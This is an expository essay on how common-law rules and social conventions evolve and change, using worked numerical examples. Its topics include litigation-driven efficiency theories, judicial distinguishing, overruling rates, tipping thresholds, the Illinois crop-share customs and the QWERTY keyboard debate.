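No one planned the economic loss rule and its exceptions. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought common law typically developed without a plan, and that this was one of its strengths. Crawford (2022) explains in *Property as Emergent Order* that Hayek used "order" to mean a situation in which people who know part of their surroundings can form expectations about the rest that will probably prove correct. Such an order can grow out of ordinary dealings, as it did among the ranchers of Shasta County. Hayek preferred law that developed gradually through many judges' decisions to law that a legislature could impose as it liked.

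The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had taken the opposite view, that there was no property before law. Crawford sides with Hume and Hayek about where property norms come from, but argues that courts and legislatures can often improve them. Other critics doubt that judges are good at improving rules. Rubin's survey cites Mario Rizzo, who argued that judges would need too much information to find efficient rules, and Peter Aranson, who compared their task to central planning. Hayek had used a similar argument against economic planners, which makes this criticism awkward for his admirers. He also accepted in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that case law could reach a dead end that only legislation could correct.

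Countries that recognise judicial decisions as a source of law tend to have more economic freedom and more developed financial markets. But they also differ from other countries in many other ways, and a rule that nobody designed can still be bad. Defenders of common law need to identify a mechanism that would replace bad rules with better ones.

### Whether bad rules attract more lawsuits

In 1973 Richard Posner, a legal scholar who later became a judge, argued that common-law rules tend to be efficient, largely because judges try to make them so. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest each argued that rules would tend toward efficiency whatever judges wanted, because people are more likely to go to court over inefficient rules, which gives courts more chances to replace them.

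To see how Rubin's version works, suppose smoke from a factory dirties the washing at nearby laundries. The factory could prevent this for 60 a year, and the laundries could prevent it for 20. It would be efficient for the laundries to prevent the damage, but the current rule makes the factory liable. Overturning the rule would save the factory 60 a year and cost the laundries 20. If the total value of all future payments is ten times the yearly amount, the factory has 600 at stake and the laundries 200.

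One day the factory lets out smoke and the laundries claim 100. As before, a trial costs each side 30. The laundries have an 80% chance of winning, and there is a 20% chance that the court will overturn the rule.

- The laundries expect 80 − 30 − (20% of 200) = 10 from a trial.
- The factory expects to pay 80 + 30 − (20% of 600) = −10, which means that it expects to gain 10.

The factory would rather go to court than pay anything, so the inefficient rule is challenged. Suppose instead that the efficient rule is already in force and the laundries have a 20% chance of overturning it. They expect 20 − 30 + 40 = 30 from a trial, while the factory expects to lose 20 + 30 + 120 = 170, so the two sides will settle and leave the efficient rule in place. Priest argued that inefficient rules make individual disputes more costly, and that people are less likely to settle when more is at stake. His version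 therefore works even if the litigants have no continuing interest in the rule.

Such a process could improve the law even if judges decided at random. Suppose courts reconsider an inefficient rule in 20% of years and an efficient one in 5%, and toss a coin each time to choose between the two. An inefficient rule then has a 10% chance of being replaced each year and an efficient one 2.5%, so in the long run the efficient rule is in force 80% of the time. But if judges choose the inefficient rule four times in five, that share falls to 50%.

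The mechanism also depends on who has the most reason to sue. Suppose the smoke comes from a hundred small workshops instead of one factory. A workshop facing a claim has only 6 to gain from a better rule, so it expects a trial to cost it 80 + 30 − 1.2, or about 109. It will settle, and the inefficient rule will survive. Jack Hirshleifer argued more generally that the law may come to favour whichever side can organise most easily. Rubin (1982) took up this argument in *Common Law and Statute Law* and concluded that interest groups could use the courts as well as the legislature. He suspected that common law seemed efficient because most of it dated from a time when such groups were expensive to organise.

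Other critics focused on what happens in court. William Landes and Richard Posner noted that a failed challenge can strengthen a bad precedent, which discourages further challenges. Hadfield, who later modelled collective enforcement with Weingast, argued that judges see a biased sample of disputes because existing rules influence which cases reach them. Zywicki (2002), in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, objected that Priest and Rubin had concentrated on litigants' demand for new rules and neglected the conditions under which judges supply them. By 1998 Rubin himself thought the evolutionary models had failed to explain why common law would be efficient, though they had drawn attention to litigants' role.

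### A dog, a leash and two judges

In *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006) assume that many judges are biased. In their model, an unleashed dog bites someone, and a court must decide whether the owner is liable. The right answer depends on how aggressive the dog is (*a*) and how crowded the place is (*d*). Both range from 0 to 1, and all combinations are equally likely. The owner should be liable if *a* + *d* is at least 1, because a leash would then have been worth the trouble.

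Suppose only the dog's temperament comes up in the first case, and the judge makes owners liable whenever *a* is at least 1/2. This rule is wrong a quarter of the time, since it excuses owners of gentle dogs on playgrounds and punishes owners of fierce dogs in empty forests. A later judge has to accept this threshold, but she can distinguish the first case based on where the bite happened. Her best rule makes owners of gentle dogs liable where *d* is at least 3/4, and owners of fierce dogs liable where *d* is at least 1/4. This reduces the error rate to one in eight.

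But suppose the second judge favours owners so strongly that she minds only wrongly holding one liable. She will excuse every owner of a gentle dog, and owners of fierce dogs wherever *d* is below 1/2. The rule is again wrong a quarter of the time, but every mistake now benefits an owner. If the same two judges had ruled in the opposite order, the first would have excused almost every owner, and the second would have made owners liable wherever *d* was at least 1/2. The rule would still be wrong a quarter of the time, but half of the mistakes would favour owners and half victims.

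Gennaioli and Shleifer also assume that changing the law is a burden for judges, who have to investigate more facts, write more, persuade colleagues and risk criticism. A moderate judge who inherits the moderate rule will distinguish it only if this burden is below 1/16, measured on the same scale as her dislike of mistakes. A judge who always favours owners, and inherits a rule that always makes them liable, would accept a burden of 1/2. Disagreement therefore speeds up legal change, and judges who agree may leave a crude rule in place even though they could improve it.

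The model's main result is that distinguishing improves the law on average if it is easy enough, even when many judges are extremely biased. Opposing biases cancel out, and each distinction brings another relevant fact into the rule. This holds only if equal numbers of judges lean each way, judges would rather avoid mistakes even when the mistakes favour the side they prefer, and they cannot base distinctions on irrelevant facts. The law becomes as efficient as a two-fact rule can be only if no judges are biased, distinguishing is easy, and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Overruling does less well than distinguishing. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, judges who replace one another's rules outright produce unstable law that rarely becomes efficient.

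### When the order of cases decides the outcome

In the dog-bite example, the law depended on which of the two judges ruled first. Scholars call such a process path-dependent. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway (2001) distinguished three forms in common law. Under increasing returns, each decision makes similar decisions more likely. In evolutionary path dependence, law changes in bursts, but always by modifying what is already there. In sequencing path dependence, the result depends on the order in which courts consider the alternatives.

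The last kind can arise with only three judges and three possible rules. Suppose the first judge ranks the rules A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. If the first case requires a choice between A and B, A wins by two votes to one. If a later case requires a choice between A and C, C wins. But if the court compares B with C first, B wins and then loses to A in a later case. If the court refuses to reopen questions it has already decided, its final rule depends on which dispute arrived first.

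Hathaway's argument holds only if courts give earlier decisions real weight, and it matters most when those decisions could easily have gone another way. A rule may also become harder to change over time because other rules come to rely on it. Bell's *Path Dependence and Legal Development* calls such a rule embedded. But a rule can last without being locked in by history. *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules* attributes the long life of the negligence rule in American accident law to its efficiency, though judges first adopted it for a different reason.

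### Thirty-five years of construction disputes

Niblett and colleagues studied whether courts converge on efficient rules. They collected the 461 state appellate decisions they could find on the economic loss rule in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. Courts applied the rule in about 63% of these cases. In 25% they used an exception that most states accept, such as the one for fraud. In the remaining 12% they used what the researchers called an idiosyncratic exception, which other courts had rejected in similar cases.

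If the efficient rule has no exceptions, all exceptions should become rarer over time. If it includes the widely accepted ones, only the idiosyncratic ones should disappear. Both kinds declined for the first two decades or so, and by the mid-1990s courts were using idiosyncratic exceptions in only about 10% of cases. Then these exceptions became more common again. The researchers, including Richard Posner, who had first proposed that common law tends towards efficiency, could find no economic change that would explain the increase. They said that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged.

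The late rise rests on fairly few cases and is only moderately strong statistically. The search also missed many early decisions that did not mention the rule by name. The differences between states are harder to dismiss. New York courts made exceptions in 16% of cases and California courts in 53%. Colorado let homeowners sue builders in tort, but neighbouring Utah did not. Regional differences, economic growth, the way states choose their judges and the judges' politics all failed to explain the variation. Courts that heard many of these cases used fewer idiosyncratic exceptions. Courts used such exceptions more often for weak plaintiffs suing strong defendants than when both sides were strong.

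A prominent decision might have given the states something to converge on. In 1986 the US Supreme Court endorsed the economic loss rule in *East River*, a shipping case that did not bind state courts. Later state decisions that cited it denied recovery 76% of the time, compared with 63% for those that did not. The case may have influenced judges, or they may just have cited it when it supported the result they wanted. Courts cited it less and less after the early 1990s.

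The study is strong evidence against the idea that common law reliably converges on one efficient rule, at least on the disputed border between contract and tort. Less controversial rules may settle faster. The study does not show that precedent fails to coordinate people. A builder in Utah needs to know what Utah courts will do, and Utah law can be stable even if a neighboring state has chosen a different rule.

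### How often high courts overrule themselves

High courts seldom overrule their own decisions. According to Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, 236 of the US Supreme Court's 29,202 rulings up to its 2024 term overturned an earlier one. The rate was about 0.3% or less for most of the nineteenth century, rose to about 2% between 1965 and 2004, and has been 1.4% since. The overturned decisions had stood for 29 years on average, but 71 had stood for a decade or less and ten for a century or more.

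State courts show a similar pattern. Keckler (2005), in *The Hazards of Precedent*, examined about 50,000 opinions of the Illinois Supreme Court from 1819 to 2005. The court had overruled 413 of them, and Keckler estimated that a decision's long-run chance of being overruled was about 1%. Buller and Huser (2019), in *Stare Decisis in Iowa*, also found fairly stable precedent, though Iowa's court has overruled itself more often in recent decades. When courts do overrule a decision, it can be soon after they made it. In three of the four states covered by *State supreme court decisions to overrule precedent, 1965-1996*, almost half of the overruled decisions had lasted less than ten years.

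Until 1966, the House of Lords treated its own decisions as binding, so only Parliament could correct them. It then announced that it would depart from a decision when this seemed right. Burrows counts 14 cases in which the House of Lords explicitly used this power before the UK Supreme Court replaced it in 2009, and three in which the Supreme Court had done so by early 2024. Both courts also overruled several decisions without mentioning the power.

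These figures do not measure how quickly the law changes. A precedent may last because it is good, and courts can narrow a bad one by distinguishing it. Many others lose influence as courts cite them less. Chang and Miller (2024), in *Decay of Precedents in State Supreme Courts*, found that citations to a decision fall by a roughly constant proportion each year. If that proportion were 7%, a decision would be cited half as often in under ten years, even if no court overruled it.

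### What slow revision costs and what it protects

A bad precedent can do harm for a long time. In 1929 the House of Lords held that people who occupied land owed trespassers no duty of care. The Lords overruled that decision only in 1972, after a six-year-old boy wandered onto a live electric railway through a fence that had been broken for months. *Anns* survived for 13 years even though the Lords already had the power to overrule it. Precedent can also make it harder to notice that a rule needs changing. As *The Path Dependence of the Law* points out, a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify the rule she applies.

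On the other hand, people make plans that depend on the rules. Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a building that will bring in 130 if the present rule lasts and 60 if a court changes it. The investment is profitable on average only if the chance of a change is below three in seven. Overruling is particularly disruptive because courts normally apply the new rule to past events too, which can upset contracts that people signed under the old one. The Congressional Research Service lists this reliance as one reason the US Supreme Court may keep a flawed precedent.

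Frequent overruling could also undermine the authority of the new rules. The Lords warned in 1972 that if each majority could replace a reasonable decision with one it preferred, the next majority could change it back, and nothing would be final. Burrows therefore thinks judges should ask how clearly wrong the old decision was and how much disruption overruling it would cause. He doubts that a precedent's age matters in itself. Hathaway thinks courts should follow precedent less strictly where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. This seems reasonable, but if a court is known to do this, people have less reason to rely on any rule in that area, including the good ones.

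A legislature can avoid some of these problems. It does not have to wait for a suitable dispute. It can announce a change in advance, leave past transactions alone and write detailed rules for a whole industry. Florida's legislature, for example, let property owners sue builders for economic losses caused by breaches of the building code, without waiting for the courts to create an exception. But interest groups lobby legislatures too. Burrows also notes that Parliament rarely has time for technical reforms, so he rejects the argument that judges should let Parliament fix their mistakes in interpreting statutes.

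If judges and legislators each expect the other to act, a rule that both dislike can survive for years. Keckler found that precedents in Illinois were unusually likely to be overruled between about 1950 and 1964, when the state's highest court seems to have reconsidered how much responsibility it, rather than the legislature, had for correcting its inferior rules. The rate of overruling then fell, but stayed higher than it had been before the surge.

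## Why a norm survives when most people would prefer another

A custom can be even harder to replace than a precedent, because no court has the job of overruling it. People have to abandon it themselves. Like the drivers who kept driving on the left, each person wants to switch only if enough others will.

Suppose that when two people meet, each gets *a* if both follow the old norm, *b* if both follow the new one, and nothing if they follow different norms. People meet at random, and a share *p* of them has switched. Following the new norm then pays *pb* on average, and keeping to the old one pays (1 − *p*)*a*. Switching pays when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which means

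p > a/(a + b).

This share is the tipping threshold. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 1.6, the threshold is about 38.5%. Everyone would be 60% better off under the new norm, but someone who expects a third of the others to have switched would get 0.53 by switching and 0.67 by staying, so she stays. The threshold falls only slowly as the alternative improves, and *b* would have to be nine times *a* to bring it down to 10%.

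Disapproval raises the threshold. If a person who has switched loses 0.8 whenever she meets someone who still keeps the old norm, switching yields 1.6*p* − 0.8(1 − *p*), and the threshold rises to 53%.

### Waiting for accidents

People sometimes don't do what is best for them because they forget, experiment, or arrive from elsewhere without knowing the custom. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) examine what happens to norms when people usually choose their best reply to what others have been doing but occasionally deviate by chance.

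In a hypothetical group of ten, nobody disapproves of deviation, and each person has a 5% chance of deviating in any period. If four deviate together, each of the other six sees that four of her nine companions (44%) have switched, and gains by following them. The whole group then switches, provided that some of the six respond before the four go back. Four or more people deviate together about once in 1,000 periods. Restoring the old norm would take six deviations, which happen together only about once in 360,000 periods, so in the long run the group follows the new norm more than 99% of the time. A norm is called stochastically stable if the share of time the group follows it doesn't shrink to zero as deviations become rarer. Usually only one norm is stochastically stable, and the group follows it almost all the time.

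Although the new norm is stochastically stable, a group of 100 would switch to it only if at least 39 people deviated together, which happens less than once in 10²⁴ periods. If a period lasted one second, the average wait would be more than two million times the age of the universe.

The stable norm need not be the better one, either. In an example from *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer 2010), two people who follow the first norm get 4 each, and two who follow the second get 3 each. If they follow different norms, the person following the first gets 0 and the person following the second gets 2. The second norm is worse for everyone but safer, and a person does better by following it once more than 40% of the others do. Returning to the first norm requires more than 60% to follow that one. The second norm is therefore stochastically stable. Game theorists call it risk-dominant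 because it is the better choice for someone who thinks her partner is equally likely to follow either norm.

This conclusion assumes that people deviate equally often under both norms. Bergin and Lipman, as Weidenholzer reports, objected that people might experiment more when they are dissatisfied. In this example, with a population of 101, it takes 40 deviations to leave the better norm and 60 to leave the safer one. But if one deviation from the better norm is as unlikely as two from the safer one, the 40 count as 80, which is more than 60, so the better norm becomes the stable one. Predictions about the very long run depend on why people break norms, which the basic model does not explain.

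### Change among neighbours

The enormous waiting time comes from assuming that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines the outcome in large populations that mix this way, but that chance deviations may determine it when people deal with only a few neighbours.

Suppose 100 people stand in a circle and each deals only with the two people beside them. If one of your neighbours has switched, 50% of the people you deal with follow the new norm, which is above the threshold of 38.5%. Two adjacent people who deviate together therefore have a reason to continue, and the people next to them have a reason to join. The new norm gains two people per period and reaches everyone in about 50 periods. With a 5% deviation rate, at least one adjacent pair deviates in about one period in five.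 In a bigger circle, the first pair appears sooner.

A new norm can spread this way only if the threshold is below one half. If disapproval raises the threshold to 53%, a person switches only when both neighbours have switched, so an isolated pair of reformers goes back to the old norm. A few people who kept the old norm could also return a circle to it after everyone else had abandoned it. Dealing with neighbours speeds up the spread of whichever norm is risk-dominant, which may be the worse one.

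Later work extended the result beyond circular networks. *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2014) showed that a new practice spreads quickly in any network if it is enough of an improvement and people's responses are noisy enough. *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) derived a limit on the expected wait that holds for any network.

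People in laboratories have not behaved quite as these models assume. In *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013), people played a game with a safe outcome and a better but riskier one. Some groups had tightly clustered networks, in which a player's contacts tend to be one another's contacts too, and others had random ones. The clustered groups did not reach the better outcome more often, although simulations had suggested they would. The players were not simply choosing the best reply to their neighbours' last choices.

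Different norms can also survive side by side when people interact mainly with their neighbours. Young describes an experiment by Centola and Baronchelli in which people earned a reward if they and a partner suggested the same name for a face. When anyone could meet anyone, a single name had displaced all the others by round 24. In a representative trial on a ring, where people met only their four nearest neighbours, five local names had appeared by round 10, with contested borders between them. No name was better than another, so none had an advantage at the borders.

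### When people hide what they want

So far we have assumed that everyone knows the others also prefer the new norm. The economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when people don't know this. People who fear disapproval may praise a norm they privately dislike, which Kuran called preference falsification. Their praise adds to the norm's apparent support, which keeps others who dislike it quiet.

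Suppose nine of ten villagers dislike a custom. One of them will criticise it whatever the others do. The other eight will speak up only after 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 people, respectively, have done so, and the tenth villager never will. One person speaks, nobody follows, and the custom appears to have 90% support. Now suppose one of the two villagers waiting for two critics becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She speaks second, the other speaks third, and the rest follow until all nine have spoken.

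The two villages look identical beforehand, even to their own inhabitants. Kuran used this argument to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including people who took part in them. The theory is hard to test because an observer who sees a norm collapse can always say afterwards that people had been hiding their dislike of it. Confidential surveys taken before the collapse would be better evidence.

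### Agreeing to leave but not on where to go

Even a majority that openly rejects a norm may be too divided over its replacement to leave it. Suppose there are two new norms, each worth 1.6 to people who match on it, compared with 1 for the old norm. If the people who switch divide equally between them, with a share *s* of the population following each, switching is better than staying when 1.6*s* > 1 − 2*s*. Each new norm then needs about 28% of the population, and together they need 56%, compared with 38.5% if the reformers had agreed on one. With three alternatives, the total rises to 65%.

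Some people also rule out certain replacements altogether. In *Coordination and Culture*, Carvalho (2010) describes two friends who want to meet at a bar, a café or a church. One is an atheist who won't go to church and the other is a teetotaller who won't go to a bar, so they can only meet at the café. Suppose meeting is worth 1 to each of them, the atheist gets 0.6 from being at the bar alone, the teetotaller gets 0.6 from being at church alone, and neither gets anything from the café itself. Both would be better off meeting at the café, but each will go only if he thinks the other is more than 60% likely to come. If neither is that confident, they will keep spending their evenings apart.

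Carvalho showed that such failures can last indefinitely across a whole population. He also found that a taboo can benefit the people who observe it. Someone with no taboos who wants the teetotaller's company has to meet him somewhere he is willing to go, so groups with strict rules can make more flexible people adapt.

### When one group gains from the old norm

Many norms suit some people. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) models a rich group and a poor group whose members have to agree on the terms of a contract. In the illustration below, the poor person's payoff comes first.

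| | Rich person offers unequal terms | Rich person offers equal terms |
|---|---|---|
| Poor person accepts unequal terms | 2, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Poor person insists on equal terms | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The equal contract produces more in total, but the rich prefer the unequal one. Under the unequal norm, a rich person gains by offering equal terms only if more than five-ninths of the poor insist on them, while a poor person gains by insisting if more than a third of the rich offer them. If deviations are accidental and the groups are the same size, the easiest way out of the unequal norm is for a third of the rich to offer equal terms by mistake, which harms their own group.

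Hwang and colleagues thought this unrealistic because the people who defy an unequal norm are usually the ones it harms. They cite an experiment by Lim and Neary in which 21% of players deviated when the best reply was the option they liked less, but only 2% did when it was the option they preferred. So they assumed that people mostly deviate towards the norm that would benefit their own group.

With this change, the size of each group matters. Suppose there are 90 poor people and 10 rich ones. The unequal norm ends only if 51 of the poor defy it in the same period, while the equal norm ends if just seven of the rich hold out for better terms. If each person has a 5% chance of deviating, seven of the ten rich will do so together about once in 12 million periods, and 51 of the 90 poor will do so far less often. With these payoffs, the unequal norm is more durable whenever the poor outnumber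 the rich by more than 1.2 to 1. Hwang and colleagues obtained a similar result for poor people who deal mainly with their neighbours while the rich have wider contacts.

The result depends on people deviating from the norm independently. Unions and political movements exist largely to get people to deviate together, as when 51 people agree to strike on Monday. The model also leaves out force and law. One of its illustrations is racial segregation on buses in the American South, but laws required that segregation in many places, so its persistence is weak evidence for a mechanism that works without laws.

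Poor information can also put a group at a disadvantage. Young describes an experiment by Gallo in which six buyers repeatedly bargained with a computerised seller over 17 tokens. The theory predicts that a group will do worse if some of its members see very few past bargains, because a few tough demands can lower their expectations. Buyers who each had four contacts ended up asking for about 10% more than buyers in a network where five of the six had only one.

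### The cost of going first

Even a person who is certain that a norm will soon change may prefer to wait. With the payoffs of 1 and 1.6, suppose she knows that everyone else will switch in ten periods whatever she does. If she switches today, she gets nothing for those ten periods, whereas if she waits, she gets 1 in each of them. Either way, she gets 1.6 per period afterwards. Everyone else can make the same calculation, and if they all wait for somebody else to begin, the norm never changes, even though they were all certain it would.

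The first people to abandon some norms faced severe consequences. In China, parents bound their daughters' feet for centuries, partly because they feared that a girl with unbound feet would not find a good husband. A European gentleman risked his honour if he refused a duel, even though accepting meant risking his life.

Young points out that prominent people are the best placed to change a norm but often the least willing to try. A politician or village elder who sets a new example will be widely noticed, but also has a reputation to lose if nobody follows. Duelling was most firmly established in the upper classes, and in the nineteenth century it was common among politicians and journalists, who might otherwise have led a campaign against it. People who cannot safely leave a norm may still be able to make it less harmful. When pistols made duels deadlier, the French kept duelling but went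 back to rapiers and adopted rules that limited the risk of serious injury.

### How Illinois farmers divide a crop

Historical cases like these rarely show what people would have done without the norm. Farm contracts are better evidence because soil quality gives some idea of what the terms would otherwise have been. Many landowners in Illinois let a tenant farm their land in return for a share of the crop. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000) analysed 935 such contracts from a 1995 survey. Over 90% gave the tenant either a half or two-thirds of the corn, and the customary share differed by region.

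| Tenant's share | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 94.8% | 14.0% |
| Three-fifths or two-thirds | 4.0% | 84.5% |

Soil in the south is poorer on average, so it makes sense that tenants there received more of the crop. But soil also varies greatly within each region, and the best farms in a county can be nearly twice as productive as the worst. On almost all farms in Tazewell County, in the north, tenants received half the crop. If the crop is worth $600 an acre on one farm and $320 on another, equal division gives the tenants $300 and $160 an acre for much the same work. Southern tenants usually received larger shares than northern ones even on land of the same quality, although wages were lower in the south.

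Landowners and tenants could have corrected for this in other parts of the contract, but they seldom did. Of the 757 contracts that divided the corn equally, 717 also divided the cost of fertiliser equally.

Young's version of the model shows how such a custom could hold. A landowner gets her share of the crop plus a fixed benefit from each neighbour who uses the same terms. Suppose the crop is worth 120, the tenant would accept 40% instead of half, and she has four neighbours who all use equal division, with each match worth 4 to her. Equal division gives her 60 + 16 = 76 and the new share would give her only 72, so she keeps equal division. If one neighbour has already moved to 40%, equal division gives her 60 + 12 = 72 and the new share gives her 72 + 4 = 76, so she changes too. The model predicts areas of nearly uniform terms with abrupt boundaries between them, and the map of Illinois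 looks much like this.

The uniformity might still be an illusion if the best tenants worked the best land and earned their higher incomes. The economists Allen and Lueck have proposed a theory along these lines. *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms* (Burke 2015) tested it with records from more than 6,000 Illinois farms between 1980 and 1994 and found no sign of such matching. Tenants on better soil kept a sizeable part of the extra value the land itself produced.

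This is good evidence that custom affects who gets what, but weaker evidence that people are stuck with a norm most of them would like to replace. Owners of good land would prefer to give tenants less than half, but their tenants would not. Burke notes that a customary share also saves both sides from long and unpleasant bargaining. Young acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between the regions may explain part of the pattern.

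Similar customs exist in other trades. Hedge funds long charged 20% of their profits whatever their size. Young traces the figure to Alfred Winslow Jones, who started the first such fund in the 1940s and claimed that Phoenician merchants had charged the same.

### Why people retire at 65

The age of 65 became the normal retirement age in several countries that had copied parts of Germany's pension system, including the United States. In the early 1960s, the American rules changed so that people could expect about the same total benefits if they retired at any age from 62 to 65. According to Young, retirements kept peaking at 65 until well into the 1990s. He thinks 65 had become a benchmark that people used because others did. Epstein and Axtell modelled a similar process in *Coordination in Transient Social Networks* (1999). In their model, a few people work out the best age to retire, a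 few choose at random, and most retire once a certain fraction of the people they know have retired.

A clearer test came later, when the government gradually raised the full retirement age, at which people can claim an unreduced pension, from 65 to 66 and beyond. In *How Sticky is Retirement Behavior in the U.S.?*, Deshpande, Fadlon and Gray used administrative records to separate the age at which people claimed their pensions from the age at which they stopped working. Claiming ages rose sharply and immediately, but many people still retired at 65 even though it was no longer the full retirement age.

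Besides habit, health insurance may help explain the peak at 65. Medicare, the public health insurance programme, still begins at that age, and *Sticky Ages* found that people whose employers offered no health insurance to retirees were more likely to keep claiming their pensions then. Deshpande and colleagues found some evidence that employers also play a part. People have little need to match each other's retirement age, since someone who retires at 67 loses much less than someone who drives on the wrong side of the road. The peak shows how long a conspicuous number can influence behaviour, but not that people are trapped by each other's expectations.

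### Is the QWERTY keyboard a mistake?

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed example of such a trap. Weidenholzer, following Mailath and colleagues, uses it to show how a large population could fail to leave an inferior standard. The economic historian Paul David popularized the example in 1985. Early typewriter makers arranged the keys partly to keep the metal type bars from jamming. Typists then learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented an alternative in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became so much faster that the training paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

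The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990, in "The Fable of the Keys". They found the Navy's study badly designed, and suspected that Dvorak, who was serving in the Navy and stood to gain from his patent, had been involved in it. They put more weight on a 1956 study by Earle Strong for the US government. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further training, they then improved more slowly than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias too. Later studies of keyboard design mostly found that Dvorak's layout had a small advantage or none.

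Liebowitz and Margolis also made an argument that does not depend on whose experiment was better. If retraining had paid for itself in ten days, a large employer could have bought new machines, retrained its own typists and kept the profit without waiting for other firms to switch. A small advantage might not have justified the cost of learning a new layout.

People are locked in to a worse standard if the alternative is better by enough to justify switching and they would switch if they expected others to. The evidence on QWERTY establishes neither condition. David may still be right that early accidents determined which layout won, since a standard can win by accident without being worse than its rivals. Computers have since removed most of the coordination problem, because anyone can change their keyboard layout in the settings. Very few people do, so the main obstacle now is probably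 the trouble of learning to type again.

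## How norms do change: thresholds, joint switches and legislation

When an old norm and a new one are equally good, the formula a/(a + b) gives a tipping threshold of one half. Experiments suggest that a much smaller group can change the norm if its members always stick to the new one.

### A quarter of the group

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people in ten online groups. Each group played Centola and Baronchelli's face-naming game with changing partners. After a group had settled on a name, people working for the experimenters began using a different one and kept using it whatever their partners did. They won over most of the others where they made up at least a quarter of the group, and failed in every group where they made up less. According to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point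 for social change*, classical stability analysis had implied that reformers would need 51%.

In a simple model, a committed quarter of a group can be enough to change the name everyone uses. Suppose each person in a large group remembers their last 11 encounters and uses whichever name they met more often. If 20% of the group are committed to the new name, about 1% of the others will by chance have met it at least six times and will switch, but the new name then stalls at about 21%. If 25% are committed, about 3% of the others switch at first, which makes the new name common enough that more people switch, until everyone has. The threshold in this example is about 24%. If people remembered only five encounters, it would be about 16.5%, because the new name is more likely to make up most of a smaller sample by chance. Centola and colleagues expected the critical size to vary with the setting.

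### When reformers pay for their own rebellion

Unlike most reformers, Centola's confederates lost nothing by persisting. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) let reformers emerge on their own. They divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. The students met in random pairs and chose blue or green.

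At first everyone earned more from blue. Then players' preferences switched at random moments, until green was better for all of them. When two players chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in their society who chose the other colour, so the first to try green paid the most. Because the players knew how preferences were changing, they could not go on believing for long that the others really liked blue, as people might in Kuran's account of hidden preferences.

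In this game the threshold depends on how large the benefit of change is compared with the maximum penalty. A benefit equal to 40% of the penalty gives a threshold of 30%, and a benefit equal to 14% gives 43%. Andreoni and colleagues expected societies to change if the threshold was below about 35%, and to stay with blue if it was higher, because too few people would be willing to go first.

| Condition | Threshold | Societies that changed |
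|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | about 40% | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest to change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |

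The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows. This is good evidence that thresholds matter, but it doesn't establish 35% as the dividing line, because nearly all of these societies had thresholds of at most 30% or at least about 40%. The other 30 societies all had a threshold of 43%, and 16 of them changed anyway. Their incentives were almost the same as in the basic version, so their expectations must have made much of the difference.

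The poll encouraged change, though it could tell players little about the others' preferences that they couldn't have worked out already. It gave everyone the same evidence at the same moment, and each player knew that the others had seen it too. Faster news discouraged change in most societies. Would-be reformers quickly saw that nearly everyone was still choosing blue, and fewer of them kept trying.

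When players could set the penalties themselves, they set them too high. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers explain that people who still preferred blue first chose high penalties for deviating. Later, even people who preferred green raised them to avoid the losses of a messy transition. Players who had just paid a large penalty were especially likely to make others pay more. Most people who started a successful change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming.

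### Why 25% is not a constant

In *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues compared 86 results from models, experiments and historical data. In the 59 cases where a minority practice became the majority one, the average threshold was about 24% in models and 27% or 28% in studies of people. Thresholds ranged from 10% to 43%, and the averages leave out groups that never tipped. Everall and colleagues measured the threshold as the share of people who had adopted the new practice when adoption was accelerating fastest, so it includes both committed reformers and people they had already won over.

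The variation in people's thresholds can matter more than the average threshold. Suppose that in a village of 100, half the people will drop a custom once 5% of the village has, and the other half only once 55% has. If reformers persuade all 50 of the willing people, the change stops there. If they instead persuade ten of the reluctant ones, the willing half follows, bringing the total to 60, and then everyone else joins. Reformers who start with the easiest converts may therefore achieve little. Berger, Efferson and Vogt show in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) that the same campaign can tip a norm, have little effect or even produce a backlash, depending on how people's thresholds are distributed.

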